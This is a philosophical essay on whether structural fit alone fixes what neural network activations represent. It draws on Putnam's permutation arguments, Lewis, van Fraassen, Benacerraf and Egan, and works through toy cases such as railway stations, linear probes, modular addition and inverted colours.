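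The remaining premise is that fit alone fixes content, which is the strong form of the structural view. Johnson, who defends a version of it, calls the existence of many equally good targets "the uniqueness problem" and treats Quine's argument about translation as one way of raising it. Johnson also describes a version of the problem, drawn from Quine's *Ontological Relativity*, that none of the replies in the dissertation's earlier chapters answers, but still thinks the theory can be defended.

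One could also keep the premise and accept the conclusion, as the philosopher Donald Davidson did for language. He saw the indeterminacy of reference as an insight rather than a defect. Williams argues that this is unacceptable, because a more general permutation argument makes it indeterminate whether words keep the same reference from one moment to the next. For example, a person might reason that Billy is running and Billy is hungry, so someone is both running and hungry. If "Billy" referred to Billy in one premise and to the Taj Mahal in the other, with the predicates adjusted to match, each premise would still be true. But the reasoning relies on the name having the same reference in both. The same problem arises for vehicles if fit is the only constraint. An interpretation could pair a vector with station A while the network processes one sentence and with station C while it processes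 the next, adjusting the distances each time to preserve the fit.

Anyone who thinks a network's states have more definite content than this must reject the premise that fit alone fixes that content. The mathematics provides no alternative, because the exceptions to Putnam's theorem only replace one kind of rival interpretation with another. The argument is therefore a reason to reject an assumption about networks, just as Putnam meant his to be a reason to reject one about language.

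### Probes trained on shuffled labels

A common experiment seems to refute the claim that shuffled interpretations fit perfectly. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict each station's position from its activation vector, and the probe does well. The researcher then shuffles the labels, so that vectors are paired with the positions of other stations, and trains a new probe, which normally does badly.

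The station example makes it possible to work this out. The distances among the vehicles add up (from A to B is 1, from B to C is 2, and from A to C is 3), so the five vectors lie on a straight line in activation space. Whatever weights a linear probe has, its predictions for these vectors therefore take the form αx + β, where x is the vector's distance from the first one. Here are the values when A and C trade places:

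| Distance x from first vehicle | Intended station | Station after the swap | Its real position (km) | Its carried-over position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | A | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | D | D | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | E | E | 12 | 12 |

With the intended pairing, α = 1 and β = 0 predict every position exactly. After the swap, the labels are the real positions 3, 1, 0, 7 and 12, and no straight line passes through them all. The best-fitting line is roughly 0.91x + 0.43. It puts C at about kilometre 0.4 instead of kilometre 3, and R² falls from 1 to 0.82. This shuffle is mild because it leaves three of the five stations in place. The average R² over all 120 labellings is 0.25. For n stations on a line, the average is 1/(n − 1), so with 500 stations the probe would find almost no linear relationship after a typical shuffle.

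Real activation vectors rarely lie on a line. If a layer has more units than there are stations, a probe can often learn even random labels perfectly. It will still fail on stations held back from training, because random labels for some stations carry no information about the labels of the rest.

The shuffled rival, though, uses the carried-over positions in the last column instead of the real ones. These are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, the same numbers the researcher had before the swap. A probe trained on them therefore receives the same vectors with the same labels, and ends up with the same weights and an R² of 1. The probe with shuffled labels fails because it changes the pairing but keeps the real positions in kilometres, whereas the rival changes both. The experiment is still a useful check that the original probe did not succeed by memorising arbitrary labels, but like the permutation test,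 it compares pairings only by distance in kilometres.

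## The reply that any further constraint is "just more theory"

Before he published the permutation argument, Putnam had used similar mathematics to argue that a theory that passes every possible test cannot be false. Metaphysical realists, again his opponents, think such a theory could be false, since we might all be brains in vats with deceptive experiences. They answered that something besides the theory, such as causation, fixes what its words refer to. If Putnam's response to them works, it threatens any attempt to add a further condition to structural fit.

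### The argument of 1977

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. Let T be an ideal theory. It is consistent, complete, simple and plausible, and it correctly predicts every observation. We leave open only whether it is true.
2. Suppose that the world has infinitely many parts, and that T implies this.
3. Because T is consistent, it has a model: a collection of items, perhaps just numbers, and an assignment of those items to T's names and predicates that makes every sentence of T true. By standard theorems of logic, T has models of every infinite size, so we can choose one with as many items as the world has parts.
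4. Pair the items of the model one to one with the parts of the world, and copy the model's relations across.
5. T's words now stand for things in the world, and every sentence of T is true of them.

Step 4 is Newman's construction, and Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the whole argument.

The permutation argument starts from one interpretation that makes a theory true and produces others. This argument needs only a consistent theory, and it can make a false theory true by reinterpreting its terms. Suppose a misprinted timetable puts station C between A and B, but B is actually between A and C. If "B" refers to station C and "C" to station B, the timetable is correct. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, calls arguments of this second type "infallibilism" arguments, because they seem to show that an ideal theory is bound to be true.

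The obvious objection is that nobody intended the new interpretation. Putnam asks what "intended" could mean here. The interpretation makes all of T true, and T contains "There is a cow in front of me" whenever there seems to be one, so the interpretation agrees with observation. It also meets every theoretical standard, because T does.

Lewis points out that the proof never uses the assumption that T is ideal. Almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation if the world has enough things in it. So if truth under some interpretation were enough for truth, the timetable would also be true.

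In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) adds a version based on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. A collection is countable if its members can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. Set theory proves that the real numbers are not countable. Yet the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that if set theory, expressed in the usual logic, has a model, it has a countable one. There is no contradiction, because the list that would count the model's "real numbers" is not in the model. We can get the countable model by removing items from a larger one and keeping the relations among the rest. All the measurements anyone could make are countable too, so the smaller model can agree with all of them.

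This version removes the one thing Newman thought we could learn from structure, the number of things in the world, at least when that number is infinite. It adds little to the problem of structural fit, because a structural account can distinguish the two models. They are not isomorphic, since a countable collection cannot be paired one to one with an uncountable one. Lewis and Button both think the general argument doesn't need the theorem.

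### Adding the constraint to the theory

A natural reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answers that it is just as puzzling how "causes" could refer to one particular relation. In his drawings of signs, holding up the sign COW again does not settle what it refers to, and neither does holding up another sign that reads REFERS or CAUSES.

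Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, spells out the procedure. If causation fixes reference, an ideal theory should include that fact, so we add "Causation fixes reference" to T. The enlarged theory is still consistent, and steps 3 to 5 apply to it as they did to T. They provide an interpretation on which "cat" might apply to cherries while "causes" stands for another relation, causes*, between cherries and uses of "cat". The added sentence is true on this interpretation. Any further sentence meant to exclude causes* also becomes part of the theory and can be reinterpreted in the same way.

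Putnam later told a parable about this, which Lampronti retells. Suppose men and women interpret English differently, but the same sentences are true for both. A man and a woman agree that causation fixes reference. They mean different things by "causation", "fixes" and "reference", but both are right, and neither could discover the difference by talking to the other.

### Conforming to a constraint

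Lewis accepts that adding sentences to the theory achieves nothing, but denies that the realist was trying to add one. The realist requires a correct interpretation to conform to the constraint, and making the statement of the constraint true is not enough. Suppose "cat" applies to cherries and "causes" means causes*. The statement of the causal constraint is then true, but the interpretation violates the constraint, because cherries don't cause people to say "cat".

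Lewis argues against a view he calls global descriptivism. People often introduce a new word with a description, as when a detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because the words in the description already refer to things. Global descriptivism extends the method to the whole vocabulary at once, so that words refer to whatever makes the total theory true. Putnam's argument shows that almost any theory would then be true, and Lewis takes this as a refutation of global descriptivism. The strong form of the structural view is much like global descriptivism, but with fit in place of truth. It holds that all the vehicles get their contents together, from whatever matches the relations among them.

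Lewis attributes part of the manoeuvre's appeal to the rules of debate, which favour the sceptic. A challenger asks how words can refer determinately, and a respondent proposes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words of that proposal refer. Repeating the proposal begs the question, and a new one invites the same challenge. But as Lewis puts it, "Truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". The original proposal may still have been correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint they describe.

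The reply also has a more respectable motive, which is the idea that people make a theory of reference true by adopting it, since language is a human convention. If they did, the constraint would depend on something people say or think, and we could reinterpret that too. Lewis rejects this idea. He takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that people's words and thoughts do not even settle what kind of fact determines reference.

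Lewis also finds Putnam's reply inconsistent. Putnam allowed that philosophers who believe in a direct, non-natural grasp of objects escape the argument, although he thought their view unscientific. But if CAUSES is only another sign, so is GRASPS. Lewis does not see why grasping the cat Nana with "noetic rays" would secure reference better than holding her in one's hands.

Devitt's *On Determining Reference* (1997) repeats his 1983 charge that the "just more theory" reply begs the question. He argues that if a causal relation explains why "cat" refers to cats, another explains why "cause" refers to causation, and the realist can keep giving this kind of answer indefinitely. Putnam in turn accused the realist of begging the question, which led the philosopher Ernest Sosa to call the dispute an impasse. Devitt disagrees because he thinks Putnam merely repeated the reply.

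By 1997, though, Devitt no longer thought the causal reply was complete. Uses of "cat" are causally related to a great many things, including dogs, so someone could define reference*, which links "cat" to dogs, and support it with a real causal relation. The realist has to explain why reference matters more than reference*. Devitt answers that reference helps explain what people do. If a woman thinks "I love that cat" and strokes Nana, a cat, interpreting her thought as being about dogs doesn't help explain why she does so.

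### What remains of Putnam's case

The strongest reason to side with Putnam comes from the realist's own scepticism. Button argues that anyone who thinks an ideal theory might be radically false must also take seriously the possibility that their words don't refer determinately, and that this possibility is incoherent.

Lampronti restates the argument as a dilemma. If the causal constraint is an empirical claim, it belongs in the ideal theory, where Putnam can reinterpret it. If it is not empirical, it has no more scientific standing than noetic rays.

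The empirical side of this dilemma seems to repeat the step that Lewis rejected. A complete science would include a theory of digestion, and we could reinterpret its sentences so that "stomach" applied to teapots. People would still digest their food, because digestion doesn't depend on the theory. Reference could likewise not depend on our theory of it. The dilemma is still a problem for a realist who claims to know which constraint is correct while also insisting that our best theories might be entirely wrong. Lewis avoids this problem by claiming only that there is some constraint, whether or not anyone can find it.

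Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that both sides have misplaced the problem. He accepts Putnam's logic and thinks it applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, since the recordings allow many translations. In his view, the paradox arises only when people treat their own language in the same way.

To show what goes wrong, van Fraassen imagines a language whose only non-logical word is "water", and a theory according to which infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. The theory is consistent, so in an infinite world some interpretation makes it true. But if there are only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false when "water" means water. An English speaker can use the word "water" to reject the other interpretations.

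According to van Fraassen, an English speaker cannot coherently deny that "cat" denotes cats, although English could have developed so that the word denoted rats. A Dutch speaker learning English can ask whether "cat" is a word for *katten*, and that is an ordinary empirical question. Van Fraassen thinks Lewis turns this sensible question about someone else's language into a confused one about our own when he asks what attaches our whole language to the world. He therefore rejects Lewis's remedy, an objective division between natural and arbitrary classes, as unnecessary.

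### A network studied from outside

A researcher who studies a network is in a position like the Dutch speaker's. "This vector stands for whatever it stands for" doesn't help, and no sentence in the researcher's own language settles what the vector stands for in the way that "'cat' denotes cats" settles what "cat" denotes. Someone who has only an unlabelled table of distances between activations is worse off, like the anthropologists with their recordings. But researchers can usually also examine the training data, trace the wiring and change the inputs.

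Suppose sensors along the track determine which of the five vectors in the station example the network produces. A train at station A triggers vector 1, and a train at station C triggers vector 3. One possible constraint is that each vector stands for the station whose sensor triggers it. This constraint rules out the shuffled mapping that pairs vector 1 with C and vector 3 with A, however well its carried-over distances fit.

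The constraint concerns a connection between the track and the network that existed before anyone described it. Putnam's manoeuvre would require adding the constraint to the theory being interpreted, but the vectors are not a theory, and the researcher's sentence about sensors doesn't add a sixth vector to them.

A structural version of the manoeuvre would treat "produces" as one more relation for the interpretation to preserve, along with distance. A defender of the shuffled rival could then define produces*, which holds between station C and vector 1 and between station A and vector 3, and the match would again be perfect. This is a good reason not to include causation among the relations to be matched. If the constraint instead limits which vector may go with which station, defining produces* does not help, because the sensor at C still does not produce vector 1. An anchor is a pairing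 that is fixed in this way by something other than structure.

Language models complicate this a little because they produce sentences. A model trained on philosophy papers might write that causation fixes the reference of its words. If we interpreted the model's text only by looking for a reading that made it true, that sentence would be just more theory. But the causal constraint concerns how the model came to use its words, so it would apply equally to a model that had never written about reference.

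### The investigator's own words

Putnam could still ask what the researcher means by "station A", "sensor" and "produces". Suppose we reinterpret the researcher's whole language so that "station A" refers to station C and "station C" to station A, and adjust every predicate to match. All the researcher's sentences keep their truth values, so "Vector 1 stands for station A and not for station C" is true on both interpretations, and "Vector 1 stands for station C" is false on both. Putnam's question therefore gives the researcher no reason to prefer the shuffled rival or to be less confident in rejecting it.

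The doubt is also not specific to networks. The same reinterpretation affects an engineer's report that the sensor at station A is broken, and a similar one affects a doctor's statement that the liver produces bile. If the doubt were a good objection to claims about what a network represents, it would be equally good against every other claim about the world. Van Fraassen answers that the researcher speaks a language in which "station A" refers to station A, and has to use that language even to state the doubt. This answer seems sufficient here.

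The case is slightly different if a language model writes the descriptions of another network's states, because the investigator is then also a network, and we can ask from outside what its words refer to. But this is the original question asked about a second system, and facts about that system's training and use could help answer it.

Lewis is sure that some constraint on reference exists, even if nobody has found it, because he finds it incredible that our words should fail to refer determinately. His reason does not extend to networks, since we can believe that a vector in a network represents nothing determinate. Someone who claims that it does represent something determinate therefore has to identify a constraint that the network meets.

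Even then, Devitt's question about reference* remains. When a train reaches station B, the sensor there produces vector 2. The train had to leave A first, so A is also a cause of vector 2. "The station whose sensor produces the vector" and "the station the train has just left" are both real relations, and neither depends on anyone's choice of words. To prefer the first, we need to say what it explains that the second does not. For example, if the network uses vector 2 to switch on the platform lights at B, the first reading explains this directly, while the second explains it only if we also assume that the network has information about which station comes after A.

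## When two isomorphic interpretations really conflict

Two researchers can describe the same vectors differently without disagreeing. If one says the vectors in the station example represent distances in kilometres and the other says miles, both can be right. But if one says the vectors represent stations and the other says they represent years, at least one of them seems to be wrong. The fit is perfect in every case, so it can't be used to tell a real disagreement from a difference in units.

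One way to test whether two isomorphic interpretations really conflict is to hold the vehicles and both interpretations fixed and imagine changes in the world. The interpretations conflict if, in some possible situation, the vehicles would be accurate under one and inaccurate under the other.

### Moving a station

Suppose again that engineers move station C to kilometre 4, and nobody retrains the network. A researcher who reads one unit of distance between vectors as 1 kilometre will say that the network now misplaces C. A researcher who reads one unit as 0.62 miles will agree, both here and about any other change to the track, so their interpretations don't conflict. A third researcher, who reads one unit as a whole mile, disagrees with both, because on that reading the vehicles misrepresented the stations' positions even before C moved. Interpretations therefore conflict when they give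 the unit different lengths, rather than different names for the same length, unless the vehicles represent only the proportions of the line.

Moving a station does not change the gap between 1900 and 1903, so the vehicles are still accurate under the years interpretation, and the two interpretations conflict. The conflict runs only one way, since 1903 is necessarily three years after 1900 and the vehicles could never be inaccurate about that. If the dates were instead the years in which five shops opened, the conflict would run both ways, because a shop that had opened a year late would make the vehicles inaccurate about the shops but not about the stations.

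The conflict comes from the relation, though, not from the years. We could follow Quine and use the years as proxies for the stations, so that the "distance" between two years is the length of track between their stations. When C moves, the "distance" from 1900 to 1903 grows to 4, and the vehicles become inaccurate. This interpretation is about years, but it agrees with the intended one in every situation.

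| Interpretation | Vehicles after C moves to km 4 | Rival to the intended one? |
|---|---|---|
| Stations, distances in kilometres (intended) | inaccurate | – |
| Stations, the same distances in miles | inaccurate | no |
| A and C swapped, distances copied from the track | inaccurate | no |
| A and C swapped, distances copied from the vehicles | accurate | yes |
| Years, gaps in years | accurate | yes |
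| Years as proxies, distances copied from the track | inaccurate | no |

A single situation can show that two interpretations conflict, but it can't rule out a conflict. The three interpretations marked "no" pass because their distances all come from the track, so they change whenever the track does.

Iwan Williams, who raised the problem about colours and colour words, gives an example that could arise in a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard yet, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, and right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the case to distinguish these two tasks, but it also separates two interpretations of the internal states that produce the answer. They could represent countries and their capitals, or how people use the names. The two structures could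 match perfectly until the capital moved.

### Parts and whole states

The test gives a different result for Putnam's cat*. Putnam reinterprets the other predicates to match, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions. By that test, the two interpretations of the whole language are not rivals, although "cat" applies to different things under each.

So indeterminacy arises at two levels, the parts and the whole state. Two interpretations can disagree about what individual vehicles stand for but agree about when the whole state is accurate. Putnam's permutation has this effect, and so does a swap of A and C that copies its distances from the track. Interpretations can also disagree about when the whole state is accurate, as the station and year interpretations do.

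The first kind stays confined to the parts only if we reinterpret everything the vehicles do. Suppose the network produces vector 3 when a train reaches C, and we take this to mean "there is a train here now". If vector 3 stands for A instead, the network is wrong every time, however carefully we have adjusted the distances. To restore agreement, we also have to reinterpret "there is a train at" as "there is a train at the station that trades places with". In *Davidson on reference*, Robert Williams (2012) shows how far such reinterpretation has to go in ordinary speech. When someone points at a ball and says "that", the permuted interpretation might have to make the word refer to the Titanic.

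Williams also describes a permutation that fails the test. Let "Asa" refer to Asa's best friend, Beth, and let "runs" apply to anyone who is the best friend of a runner. "Asa runs" then seems to be true exactly when Asa runs. But if Beth had never been born, Asa could still run, and the reinterpreted sentence would be false because it requires Beth to exist. Proxies of this kind are therefore whole-state rivals, though in rather remote situations. Williams notes that a defender of the permutation argument can avoid the problem by choosing proxies that exist whenever the originals do, such as the set whose only member is Asa.

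### Translation manuals and measuring scales

Quine thought there was no fact about reference except relative to a chosen manual of translation. His best argument is that nothing could count as evidence for one manual over another. He put it this way: "Save the structure and you save all" (quoted in Gibson, *Quine on Matters Ontological*). He compared asking what reality is like apart from human categories to asking how long the Nile is apart from miles or metres.

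Quine still cared about truth. Greimann quotes him rejecting the idea that we can stand back and accept as true all the alternative accounts of which objects exist. Quine said this idea confuses truth with evidential support. In our own language we translate each word as itself, so "rabbits" refers to rabbits, and there is no further question about its reference.

But the argument covers only proxy interpretations, which reinterpret the parts without changing the conditions under which the whole is accurate. Interpreting the vectors as gaps in years does change those conditions, because the position of station C then has no bearing on whether the vectors are accurate. A network also doesn't come with a home manual. If one researcher chose a manual about stations and another chose one about years, and no further fact decided between them, then whether the network had made a mistake about C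 would depend on whose manual you used. That is much harder to accept than Quine's comparison with miles and metres suggests.

Davidson took the comparison further, arguing that indeterminacy hides nothing because it shows only that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant". *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) collects Davidson's examples. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, or 0 degrees Celsius, and having two numbers for the temperature doesn't make it less definite. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options relative to one another, so do −17, −2 and 13. The second set is the first multiplied by 15, minus 32, so the middle option is still halfway between the others.

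Temperature scales are a good analogy for interpretations that pass the test. A formula converts readings from one scale to the other, and a correctly converted reading is either right on both scales or wrong on both. A permutation converts one interpretation into another in the same way. It is less clear what Davidson should say about the words themselves. His official view was that "English" names a cluster of languages, with "Asa" referring to Asa in one and to her proxy in another. Robert Williams asks what could make this so, since the facts about the speakers are the same for every language in the cluster. He thinks Davidson might have done better to treat theories of reference as tools. Two theories that contradict each other could then both be useful, just as two contradictory bedtime stories can both help a child to sleep.

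The analogy fails for whole states. Williams also discusses one way to handle several acceptable interpretations, which is to call a sentence true only if it is true under all of them. This changes nothing for permutations, because they agree about every sentence, just as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't affect whether a thermometer reading is true. But if stations and years were both acceptable, then once C had moved, the vehicles would be neither accurate nor inaccurate. They could never be inaccurate, because they can't be wrong about the years.

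### A map of the wrong city

A structuralist can try to remove the conflict by saying that the vectors represent only what all the matching interpretations share, which is five items on a line with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 5. On this view, interpreters add everything else, including the stations or years, and none of it belongs to the content.

The best argument for this comes from arithmetic. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Each is then told which sets the numbers are. Both take 1 to be the set whose only member is the empty set, but they build the later numbers differently:

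- For Ernie, the next number after x is the set containing x and all the members of x, so 17 has 17 members.
- For Johnny, the next number after x is the set containing only x, so 17 has one member.

Ernie and Johnny agree on every sum and every prime, but Ernie says that 3 is a member of 17 and Johnny says it isn't. No fact about arithmetic or counting could settle the dispute, and infinitely many other ways of constructing the numbers from sets would work as well. Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not sets, or objects of any kind, and that being 3 is just coming after 2 and before 4 in a series of the right sort.

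By the rivalry test, too, the two constructions don't conflict over arithmetic. This is weak support, because true arithmetical sentences are true in every possible situation, so the test also can't distinguish "7 is prime" from "9 is odd". Not everyone accepts Benacerraf's conclusion. Gómez-Torrente (2015) agrees that the numbers could not be these sets, but argues from the essences of numbers and sets, and leaves open the possibility that numbers are things of some other kind.

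Isomorphism is not quite enough even here. Benacerraf describes a way of rearranging the whole numbers so that there is still a first, a second, a third and so on, but no procedure can always determine which of two numbers comes earlier. The new series is isomorphic to the usual one, but nobody could count with it. Benacerraf therefore requires an order that people can compute, and criticises Quine for accepting any series with the right structure.

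A more important difference between stations and numbers is that numbers, according to Benacerraf, have no properties except their relations to one another, which is why it is pointless to ask which objects they are. Ordinary objects that form a series must have other properties too, and we must be able to pick them out without mentioning their place in the series. Station C, for example, has platforms and a ticket office, so someone who asks whether a vector stands for C or for 1903 is not making Ernie and Johnny's mistake.

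Structuralists have the most trouble explaining misrepresentation. Suppose a visitor to Graz uses a map of Linz and gets lost. If the map's content is only its layout, it represents at most that something, somewhere, is laid out this way, which is true because Linz is. Even if Linz were rebuilt, Newman's theorem implies that some other collection would have suitable relations, so a map with purely structural content could hardly be wrong about anything.

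The natural reply is that the map is wrong about Graz, because the visitor is using it there. This reply works, and Cummins's distinction between content and target allows it, but it makes accuracy depend on something other than structure, namely whatever makes Graz the target. The structuralist can still hold that content is pure structure, but then content alone no longer determines when the map is wrong.

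It is also hard to say what makes Graz the target. Suppose a good surveyor maps Linz, while a hopeless surveyor tries to map Graz and by a fluke produces an identical map. Either map would mislead a visitor to Graz. If the visitor's use fixes the target, both are bad maps of Graz. If the surveyor's work fixes it, the first is an accurate map of Linz used in the wrong city, and the second is a bad map of Graz. Either answer seems defensible, and we can't choose between them by examining the ink.

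Structuralists can point out that structure is often useful without any of this. Li and colleagues mention that structural similarity is enough to build a bilingual dictionary by matching two sets of word vectors. But such a dictionary only pairs words with words, so it could be perfect even if we had no idea what either language was about.

### How much indeterminacy is tolerable

Lewis thinks some indeterminacy is real and no cause for alarm. His example, taken from Hartry Field, is the word "mass" as Newton used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Each fits much, but not all, of what Newton said. Lewis thinks that in such a case the word refers equally to both. This indeterminacy is moderate because the candidates have a great deal in common. He even allows that rabbit parts or brief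 stages of rabbits may be almost as good candidates as rabbits for the meaning of Quine's "gavagai". But he finds it incredible that indeterminacy could be radical, so that a word might refer to anything at all, and he treats any argument for this as a puzzle to solve.

Lewis's division between radical and moderate cases is not the same as the division between parts and wholes. "An object's mass stays the same as it speeds up" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so a moderate case can change the truth value of a whole sentence. A permutation that makes "cat" apply to cherries is as radical as possible about the word, but it changes no sentence's truth value. So we can't tell whether two interpretations really conflict just from how strange one of them looks. Suppose the five vectors fit the midpoints of the platforms as well as they fit the ticket offices. These are moderate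 rivals, and passengers would never notice the difference, but a network that stops trains would have to use the right one.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks scientists can do without a fact about what a state represents. In the 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan argues that the vehicles in a brain are real, but that no special relation ties them to what they are about. In Egan's view, investigators ascribe content because it is useful to them. In a precis of the book for the *Brains Blog*, Egan calls such an ascription a "gloss", meaning an informal description, and holds that states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

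The best argument for this view is that an explanation doesn't seem to need the gloss. A full theory of an ability covers what mathematical function the system computes, how it computes it, and which features of the surroundings reliably correlate with which internal states. This is enough to explain why the system succeeds. In the station example, the theory would include the sensors, the distances and whatever the network does with them. Saying that vector 3 represents station C would link that account to our ordinary way of describing the task and let us call some runs mistakes.

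Egan applies this to a frog that snaps at passing flies. The state that triggers the snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment might say that the state means "fly", someone studying how the frog survives might say "food", and someone studying the mechanism might say "small dark moving thing". These glosses are whole-state rivals. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the state is accurate under the third gloss and inaccurate under the other two. Egan accepts that whether the frog has made a mistake therefore depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain.

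Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, calls the gloss a way of "marketing one's research". Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that Egan infers too much from the frog and similar cases. Even if we can't say exactly what a state represents, it may still represent something, and our interests may not decide what. Some ascriptions are plainly worse than others. Iwan Williams imagines that the distances among states in a frog's brain happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a remote galaxy. No investigator would adopt the gloss that those states represent the asteroids, and the reason concerns the frog, whose success in catching flies has nothing to do with asteroids.

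Egan can agree that the frog's surroundings limit the choice of gloss, so the dispute is over whether they ever limit it to one. Orlandi points out that the same barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. If the air pressure falls before a storm, a barometer that measures pressure is still accurate, but one installed as an altimeter overstates the plane's height. A pilot who trusts it is in danger whatever an investigator is studying. Egan could answer that people gave the instrument its job by installing it. A realist about content then has to find something that does the same for a frog or a network, and the obvious candidates are natural selection and training.

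## Symmetric targets and what can be matched without labels

Someone who thinks copied distances shouldn't count can rule out shuffled rivals by requiring a match to the target's own relations. This doesn't rule out mirror rivals, because they preserve those relations. On the symmetric line, the stations P, Q, R and S are at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 7. Two interpretations fit. One pairs vectors 1 to 4 with P, Q, R and S, and the other pairs them with S, R, Q and P.

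As long as the vectors represent only distances, these two interpretations don't conflict as wholes. If engineers move Q to kilometre 3, the vectors become inaccurate by the same amounts under both. The same is true of any other change to the track, because the distances among the vectors are the same in both directions. But suppose the network also produces vector 1 to signal that a train is standing at the station that vector represents. The train is at P under one interpretation and at S, 7 km away, under the other. The interpretations now conflict, and neither needs a strained meaning for "train", "at" or "distance".

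A single anchor is enough to decide between them. If something other than structure pairs vector 1 with P, then vector 4, at distance 7, must go with S, and the other two pairings follow. If someone wrongly pairs vector 1 with S, the other vectors can still be matched consistently, so the mistake can't be detected from the distances. An anchor at the midpoint of the line would not help. If there were a fifth station at kilometre 3.5, reversing the line would leave it in place, so knowing which vector stands for it would not settle how to match the rest.

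### Clock arithmetic

Addition modulo a prime number p has far more symmetry. It works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to p − 1, and these numbers are called residues. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Researchers who study how small networks learn arithmetic often use p = 113.

The items are the residues, and the relation holds among a, b and c when a + b = c. Now multiply every residue by the same number k, which can be anything except 0. With p = 7 and k = 3, this gives:

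| Residue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three times the residue** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying by 3 modulo 7 turns the sum 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. This works for every sum because k(a + b) = ka + kb. Multiplication by k also never sends two different residues to the same residue. If ka and kb were equal modulo p, then p would divide k(a − b). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it would have to divide a − b, so a and b would be the same residue. The multiplication is therefore a one-to-one pairing of the residues that maps the full addition table to itself.

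There are no other automorphisms. If an automorphism sends 1 to the residue k, it must send 2 to 2k, because 2 = 1 + 1, then 3 to 3k, and so on. The table therefore has p − 1 automorphisms, including the trivial one, where k = 1. For p = 113 there are 112, so the nontrivial ones turn any interpretation that fits into 111 others that fit equally well.

A network could do these sums by placing each residue a at a/7 of the way round a circle and adding the angles. Placing a at 3a/7 of the way round would work equally well. The point one seventh of the way round would then stand for 5 instead of 1, and the two arrangements can't be distinguished using the addition table alone.

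One anchor is again enough, unless it is on 0, which every automorphism leaves in place. Adding a relation would also work. If the network's states mirrored multiplication as well as addition, k would have to satisfy k(ab) = (ka)(kb) for all a and b, and only k = 1 does.

### How many anchors a target needs

If one pairing preserves the target's relations, applying the target's automorphisms to it gives all the others, so there are exactly as many such pairings as automorphisms. A set of anchors singles out one pairing if only the trivial automorphism leaves every anchored item in place.

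| Target and relation | Perfect pairings | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stations at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12 km, by distance | 1 | 0 |
| Stations at 0, 2, 5 and 7 km, by distance | 2 | 1 |
| Residues modulo 113, by addition | 112 | 1 |
| Twelve stations evenly spaced on a ring, by distance | 24 | 2 |
| Five railway companies, by "is a different company from" | 120 | 4 |

The number of perfect pairings is a poor guide to the number of anchors needed. The residues have 112 perfect pairings and need one anchor, while the ring has 24 and needs two. An anchor at one station on the ring rules out rotations, but we can still flip the ring about that station. A second anchor rules out the flip unless it is directly opposite the first. The companies are the worst case, since knowing which vector goes with one company doesn't help us match the others until only one is left.

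Left and right hands are an example of the mirror case. If the distances between ten vectors match those between the fingertips of a perfectly symmetric person standing with both arms at their sides, they match just as well with left and right exchanged. One anchor, such as the left thumb, is enough to tell the hands apart. Without an anchor, measuring the same distances more precisely won't help, but adding the heart as an eleventh point might, because it lies slightly to the left and so is a little nearer to the left thumb. The difference is only a few centimetres, so if the distances between the vectors are off by more than that, the reversed body may fit better.

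### Inverting the colours

In 1689, John Locke imagined that violets might produce in one person the experience that marigolds produce in another, and philosophers have argued about such cases since. Both people would call violets blue and sort flowers in the same way, so neither would notice the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* presents such cases using a circle of hues, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. Rotating the circle by half a turn swaps the colours in each pair and preserves all distances round the circle, so the rotation is an automorphism.

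But colours differ in more than hue. Yellows are most vivid when they are quite light, while reds and blues are most vivid when they are darker. Someone whose colour experiences were rotated by half a turn would therefore judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and other people would notice. The psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out three other inversions that avoid this problem, including one that exchanges only red and green. Even these have a problem, because people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. The philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that no possible space of experienced qualities could be symmetric. The residues show that a network's target can be symmetric, whether or not Hilbert and Kalderon are right about experience.

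Language models learn some of this structure from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence by comparing models' representations of 18 common colour terms with CIELAB. In the best layers of one model, BERT, the rank correlation was about 0.25 when the terms appeared in sentences. In both spaces, violet was close to purple and pink and far from olive and grey, but the finer order within such clusters did not match consistently. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), others have since reported related findings for more language models.

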